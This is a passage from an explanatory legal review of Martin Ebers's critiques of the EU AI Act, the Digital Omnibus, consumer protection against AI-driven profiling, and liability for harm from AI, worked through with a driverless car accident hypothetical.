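- The number was a political choice. France and Germany, he writes, lobbied successfully to keep the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

Lobbying may explain the number, but that doesn't make it wrong. The argument about smaller training runs matters more, as a calculation that is not Ebers's shows. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needed 10^25 operations needs about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later and about 2.8 × 10^23 after two years. A developer could then match the older model and stay far below the Act's threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and would have missed even more such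 models.

Whether cheaper training creates a gap in the AI Act depends on what the threshold is for. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so a cheaper model that only matches last year's best may no longer qualify anyway. But progress in other models doesn't make it less dangerous, since it can still help someone make a weapon if the older model could.

Compute remains useful as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and small developers need not pay for evaluations to prove that they are below the threshold. Under the Act, exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. In keeping with this, Ebers recommends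 that the Commission revise the threshold in light of real-world evidence and supplement or replace it with benchmarks.

### How Ebers would repair the Act

Ebers thinks the Commission can correct much of this without a new law. It can issue guidelines on how the high-risk duties apply to different technologies and how the Act relates to other EU laws. It can use delegated acts to change Annex III, the conditions for exemptions and the compute threshold. Standards and codes of practice can supply methods for measuring risk. But he thinks only the legislature can resolve contradictions between laws, and it would have to align definitions in sector laws and name a lead authority.

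Some of these proposals would achieve less than Ebers hopes. He wants benefits to count as an independent criterion when the Commission revises Annex III. But Article 7 lets the Commission remove a use from the annex only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection, so large benefits alone would not be enough. Guidelines could not remove these conditions, because they can only interpret the Act, not change it.

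The plan also relies on instruments whose legitimacy Ebers questions elsewhere. Even in this paper he reports concerns about the Commission's power to amend Annex III, and then asks the Commission to use it. The conflict is manageable for delegated acts, because Parliament or the member states can block each one, and in 2021 he had accepted them for the high-risk list if the public had a say. It is more serious for standards and codes, because elected bodies have much less control over them. He tries to limit the danger by asking the drafters of codes to keep to the Act's wording. That doesn't help much where the wording is vague, and he says the rules on systemic risk are very vague.

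### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The legislature has since taken up some of his complaints, though there is no evidence that it did so because of him. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026.

| Complaint in 2024 | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machinery makers face two sets of rules | AI in machinery moves to the Machinery Regulation; the Commission must add matching requirements that apply by August 2028 |
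| Other product laws, such as the one on medical devices, overlap with the Act | The Commission can limit AI Act duties where a product law protects people at least as well |
| Harmless systems count as high-risk | A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes, for example, systems that only add convenience, unless their failure endangers people |
| Providers must show that minor Annex III tools are not high-risk | Registration becomes simpler, but the duty to document the assessment stays |
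| Several authorities may supervise one system | The AI Office alone supervises more systems, and authorities must cooperate more closely |
| The definition of AI is too broad | None |
| The 10^25 threshold is arbitrary | None |
| Nobody weighs benefits against risks | None |

The Omnibus mostly addresses Ebers's complaints about duplication and does not change the theory behind the Act. Under the new rule on product laws, the Commission may relax a duty because another law protects patients equally well, but not because an opaque device is more accurate. Lawmakers justified their new ban on AI-generated intimate images at some length, giving more explanation than Ebers found for the additions of 2023.

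Companies may notice the later deadlines more than the simpler rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises businesses that the extra time does not materially reduce their work. It also notes that negotiations on changes to the GDPR continue. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, the EU plans a "digital fitness check" in early 2027 to examine the cumulative effect of its digital rules. This broader review may come closer to the analysis of overlaps that Ebers requested.

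### Should other countries copy the Act?

Ebers advises lawmakers outside the EU not to copy the AI Act, and doubts that they will. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad, which happens when companies follow them everywhere or when other countries pass similar laws. Ebers is concerned with the second route. Many countries used the GDPR as a model, but it deals with one problem, privacy, while AI raises many loosely connected ones. Governments that all endorse "fairness" disagree about what it requires of facial recognition. The AI Act also depends on EU laws on product safety, discrimination and data protection, so a country that adopted it alone would get only part of the EU's rules for AI.

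Ebers would not welcome other countries copying the Act either, because they would import its mistakes and the world would lose the chance to compare different approaches. Countries whose powers are not limited like the EU's could also protect fundamental rights more directly. The Omnibus gives his caution some support, since a country that had copied the 2024 text would have adopted deadlines and duties that the EU changed two years later. Companies may still apply EU rules worldwide to avoid building separate versions. Risk-based regulation in general may also still spread, and Ebers lists risk-based laws, plans or guidance from Canada, Brazil and the United States.

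### Reception

CCIA used the study to call for lighter regulation. In its June 2024 press release, it stressed legal uncertainty, overregulation and compliance costs, and warned other lawmakers against adopting the EU's approach without careful thought. It did not mention Ebers's argument that a risk-based method protects fundamental rights poorly, or the care robots and health apps that he considers under-regulated. Biometric Update's trade press report *EU AI Act should revise its risk-based approach* summarised the study, disclosed who had commissioned it and quoted CCIA.

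The journal's acceptance of the shorter version is better evidence of the paper's scholarly standing than this publicity. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions on some points. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying with Responsibility* presents a study by Philipp Hacker, Robert Kilian and Jana Costas, based on fifteen interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. They recommend more sector-specific treatment of high-risk systems, fewer duplicate assessments and clearer rules for general-purpose AI. Their study also had industry support, from the German AI Association, and was not a reply to Ebers. The researchers want simpler rules without weaker protection. They also call for clearer liability along the chain of companies that build and use an AI system, a demand largely missing from Ebers's 2024 paper.

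## Who should answer, in Ebers's view, when AI harms or manipulates people?

In a 2021 article on AI and EU consumer law, Ebers examines which claims a consumer already has against the business that used or sold the AI and against its producer, and where those claims fail. He does not name one party who should always pay. He finds that EU law gives consumers fairly strong rights to a repair or refund, but protects them poorly against manipulation and leaves most questions of damages to national law.

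For example, a consumer buys a driverless car from a dealer whose advertising draws on her online profile. Months later the manufacturer sends out a software update, and the next evening the car fails to recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat and hits him, breaking his leg. The buyer has a contract with the dealer and can rely on consumer law. The pedestrian has no contract with any of them, so he depends on tort law, which covers harm between strangers.

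### Before the sale: profiling and manipulation

Ebers distinguishes traders that use AI in their own dealings with customers from traders that sell AI to customers. In the first case, he worries most about unequal information. The trader may know a great deal about the customer, who usually doesn't know that the trader has personalised the advertisement, the price or the contract terms.

*The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* divides personalised marketing into three stages. A company collects data such as a person's location and browsing behaviour, infers her interests and psychological traits, and then chooses a message or price for her. Ebers and Navas (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Protection* that companies can combine such profiles with behavioural economics to exploit a consumer's biases or her willingness to pay,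 a practice known as behavioural microtargeting. For example, a buyer's profile might suggest that she has just had a child, reads about road accidents late at night and hates to miss an offer. A car dealer could then show her a safety advertisement at midnight, with a discount that ends the next day.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's general law on how businesses may treat consumers, covers part of this. If the discount does not end the next day, the advertisement is misleading and therefore unlawful. If it does end, the case is harder, because the directive's ban on aggressive practices requires some form of pressure, and Ebers notes that subtle nudging normally involves none. The directive gives extra protection to vulnerable consumers, but defines them by infirmity, age or credulity. Ebers agrees with scholars who find this too static, because a trader with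 enough data can exploit a weakness that lasts one evening. Traditional contract law also helps little, because doctrines such as duress and mistake do not fit an advertisement that neither threatens nor deceives.

The law has since moved closer to his view. In guidance from December 2021, the Commission accepted that authorities may judge a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the one person it targets, though the guidance does not bind courts. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU Court of Justice recognised that cognitive biases can impair a consumer's decisions even under the "average consumer" test.

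The AI Act's ban on manipulation probably does not cover the midnight advertisement. Article 5 prohibits manipulative techniques that distort a person's decision, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A second ban, on exploiting vulnerabilities, has the same condition and covers only age, disability and a person's social or economic situation. Paying somewhat too much for a car is unlikely to count as significant harm, although a ruinous loan might. Under the recitals, common, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative, so the question largely falls under consumer law.

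Consumer law also contains duties to inform, but Ebers considers them very limited. A seller must tell a buyer that an automated system personalised her price, but need not explain how it did so or disclose what other customers pay.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on such practices, the Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban all traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A similar ban in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms. The proposal also extends the definition of vulnerability to any circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) consider this an important clarification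 in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The wider definition partly meets Ebers's complaint about static categories, but a court might not find being tired for one evening grave enough.

The proposal does less about profiling itself. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiles only if the trader uses sensitive data, such as health data, or knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. The rule on personalised prices protects only minors and vulnerable consumers. The impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which is close to the practice Ebers describes. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 leaves out this broader ban. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, objects that consumers remain unprotected against the online tracking and data trade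 that make such profiles possible. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes parts of the proposal on behalf of the digital rights group EDRi but thinks it leaves too much responsibility with users.

Article 10 would also let the Commission add designs to a blacklist by delegated act. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. Ebers's 2021 argument against letting the Commission add AI bans in this way seems to apply here, because a trader cannot justify a blacklisted practice under any circumstances. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions.

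### What the buyer can claim from the dealer

Two directives from 2019, one on the sale of goods and one on digital content and services, determine what the buyer can expect of her car. Because the car cannot drive without its software and the dealer sold both together, the directive on goods makes the dealer responsible for the software as well, even if another company wrote it. If she later buys a parking app from a different firm, she has to turn to that firm when the app fails.

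A product conforms to the contract if it has the agreed qualities and meets objective criteria, such as fitness for its usual purpose and the performance that consumers can reasonably expect. Ebers stresses that a trader cannot avoid the objective criteria by calling its AI "beta software" in the standard terms. The dealer would have to tell the buyer about the specific shortcoming, and she would have to accept it expressly and separately. The dealer must also make sure she gets the updates needed to keep the car in conformity, including security updates, for as long as she can reasonably expect them.

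A court would struggle to decide what a buyer can reasonably expect of a driverless car. In 2021 there were no technical standards for AI that it could refer to, and a system that keeps learning has no fixed quality to measure. Ebers wonders whether a subjective test, based on what the parties agreed, would suit digital products better. That would hardly help buyers, since the trader usually writes the agreement and could promise very little.

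Ebers also expects buyers to struggle to prove that a product is faulty, because AI systems are so complex and opaque. If a fault appears within a year, the law presumes that it existed at delivery, but the buyer normally has to show that there is a fault. Ebers probably overstates the problem for a car that drives into a pedestrian. The EU Court held in *Faber* (2015), a case under the earlier sales directive, that a consumer need not prove what caused the lack of conformity, so it should be enough to show that the car does not do what it should. His argument is stronger for products whose errors are hard to notice, such as a health app that gives some users slightly worse advice.

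If the buyer succeeds, she can demand a repair or replacement and, if that fails, a lower price or her money back. These remedies don't depend on whether the dealer was at fault. Damages, such as the cost of a rental car, can depend on fault because the directives leave them to national law. German law presumes that the dealer was at fault but lets the dealer prove otherwise, which should not be hard if the manufacturer wrote the faulty update. Ebers thinks this gap is hard to reconcile with the directives' aim of a high level of consumer protection, and he supports EU rules on damages for digital content.

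The same gap appears when the trader's own AI causes a breach of contract. Suppose the dealer's ordering system cancels the delivery for no discoverable reason, and the buyer has to rent a car for a month. Ebers writes that most lawyers treat software as a tool, so a court would examine what the people at the dealership did. The more autonomous the system, the less a court can blame them for a particular error. Some scholars would therefore treat the system like an employee whose mistakes count as the dealer's own, and others would even give it limited legal capacity.

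Ebers observes that comparing AI to an employee leads to strict liability in most cases, but he does not adopt the comparison. It isn't a complete solution under German law, because an employer is liable under a contract for an employee's fault, so a court would need a standard of fault for machines. The court could ask what a careful human would have done, but that test is of little use for tasks that no human could perform.

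### The pedestrian's claims under the older rules

The pedestrian is in a better position than most people whom AI injures, because he will normally get compensation without proving anything about the software. Under the German Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must pay for injuries caused by the vehicle's operation even if the keeper is not at fault. Liability for driverless operation is limited to €10 million per accident, and compulsory insurance covers the claim.

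The insurer can then try to recover its money from the manufacturer, so product liability decides whether the manufacturer bears the cost in the end. It also matters to an owner whose own car injures her, since she can't sue herself. Many scholars expect liability to move to manufacturers because they think users cannot answer for what the car does. In *Autonomous Vehicles and AI*, Ebers asks whether German and European product liability law leads to this result. Pütz, Murphy and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does. In *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*, they found several barriers in Germany to shifting costs from the owner to the manufacturer.

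A claim against the manufacturer can rest on two laws. Section 823 of the German Civil Code requires intent or negligence, although courts presume negligence once the injured person proves that a defective product caused the injury. The Product Liability Act, which carries out an EU directive from 1985, requires no fault at all. Both laws require a defect, and German lawyers distinguish three kinds:

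- A manufacturing defect affects individual items, for example one car with a badly fitted camera.
- A design defect affects the whole series, as when the software in every car overlooks dark coats.
- An instruction defect lies in missing or poor warnings, for example a manual that does not mention that the system works badly in fog.

The pedestrian's accident points to a design defect, because every car of that type received the same update. To prove the defect, he would have to show what level of safety the public may expect, which Ebers thinks is increasingly hard to do for AI. A court could compare the car with a careful human driver, who would have seen him, or with other driverless cars, which might have missed him too. If the court compared it with the human driver, the manufacturer could lose even though its cars cause fewer accidents overall.

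The pedestrian must also show that the defect caused the injury. Ebers lists other weaknesses of the 1985 directive. It leaves unclear whether software is a product, and it excludes services. A producer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time (the "development risks defence").

The update complicates the claim because the Product Liability Act covers only defects that existed when the manufacturer put the car on the market, and this one arose later. The pedestrian might have to rely on Section 823, under which manufacturers must monitor their products after sale, warn users about dangers and, in serious cases, recall the product. A manufacturer that knew of several near misses and did nothing would be negligent, but one that withdrew the update within hours might not be.

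Ebers concludes that fault-based liability usually gives unsatisfactory results for AI, because a careful operator is not liable for harm caused by the system's unpredictable behaviour. Only strict liability would change that. Most member states reserve strict liability for particular dangers, such as animals or hazardous activities, and it is unclear whether courts can extend these rules to AI. German traffic law imposes strict liability for cars, but this does not help someone injured by a care robot in a nursing home.

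### The same accident under the new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive. It entered into force in December 2024 (Latham & Watkins, *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force*, 2024), and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The old rules still govern products put on the market before that date, so they will apply to many accidents for years.

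| Question | 1985 directive | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Unclear | Yes, including AI systems |
| Is the manufacturer liable for a defective update? | Doubtful | Yes, if the update was under its control; also for missing safety updates |
| Must the manufacturer hand over evidence? | Left to national law | Yes, once the claim is plausible, as far as necessary and proportionate |
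| Who proves the defect and its effect? | The injured person | The injured person, with the help of several presumptions |
| Can the manufacturer plead that the defect was undiscoverable? | Yes, unless national law excludes this | Yes, unless national law excludes this |

If the manufacturer instead sold the car after the deadline, the pedestrian can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the driving logs and the tests done before the update. If the manufacturer fails to produce them, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court also presumes this if the car broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such accidents, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury.

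Driving into a visible person looks like an obvious malfunction, but the manufacturer might reply that no system recognises everybody at dusk. The pedestrian can then rely on a rule for technically complex cases. If he still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, he only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. According to the recitals, he does not have to explain how the AI works to show these difficulties. The manufacturer may rebut each presumption.

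These changes meet most of Ebers's objections from 2021 but leave open how much safety people may expect. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after its sale, but the Directive does not specify whether they should compare a driverless car with a human driver. It also covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. The buyer could not use it to recover what she overpaid because of her profile.

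### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022, the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product rules. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those against people who use AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage, and a "presumption of causality" would have eased the victim's burden of proof.

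Suppose a taxi company runs the car and has ignored the manufacturer's instruction to clean the sensors. The pedestrian can prove this negligence and that the car's failure to react caused his injury, but he may be unable to prove that clean sensors would have made the software react. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed that link if it was reasonably likely, and the company could have rebutted the presumption. But the pedestrian would still have had to prove negligence, so the proposal would not have solved the problem Ebers raises, where a careful operator's machine behaves unpredictably.

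The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, the Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement". CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticised the decision, arguing that neither the new product rules nor national law deals well with cases such as a hiring tool that discriminates against applicants. CDT's *AILD withdrawal Joint Open Letter* (2025) gives the example of an insurance customer who would have to prove that one specific AI system had discriminated against her. Its signatories want any replacement to include liability without fault, which fits Ebers's diagnosis better than the withdrawn text did.

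### Producers, operators and harm to rights

Two other private law scholars say more directly than Ebers who should pay. Gerhard Wagner focuses on producers, because the manufacturer of an autonomous system decides how it behaves, while its user has little influence. Liability therefore gives the manufacturer a reason to make the system safer. Accordingly, in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, Wagner (2022) praised the draft product rules for breaking new ground and doubted that the EU needed a separate AI directive yet.

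A producer-only approach works well for the faulty update, which only the manufacturer could have tested, but it is less convincing for the dirty sensors. Ebers's article leaves more room for holding the operator liable, because he considers claims against both producers and operators and sees gaps in both. But the keeper's liability already protects the pedestrian in either case, so a producer-only approach would do the most damage where no such rule exists.

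Christiane Wendehorst (2022), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a liability regime must address both safety risks, such as a broken leg, and risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and manipulation. She wants to build that regime on the duties in the AI Act. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, also sees the AI Act and the liability proposals as inherently linked, and calls the Commission's approach half-hearted.

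Ebers's consumer work is closer to Wendehorst's than to Wagner's because it deals with practices such as profiling and unfair scoring, which rarely injure anyone physically. But he looks for answers mainly in consumer and data protection law, where people can already get compensation in some cases. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage, including non-material damage, if a company breaks its rules. Since 2022, victims of unfair commercial practices have also had a right to remedies such as damages or a price reduction.

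The buyer could therefore sue over the midnight advertisement if a court found it unfair. She would still have to show what it cost her, and she might have bought the same car anyway. The presumptions in the 2024 Directive do not apply to this claim, and Ebers does not propose a way to measure such a loss in his 2021 article.
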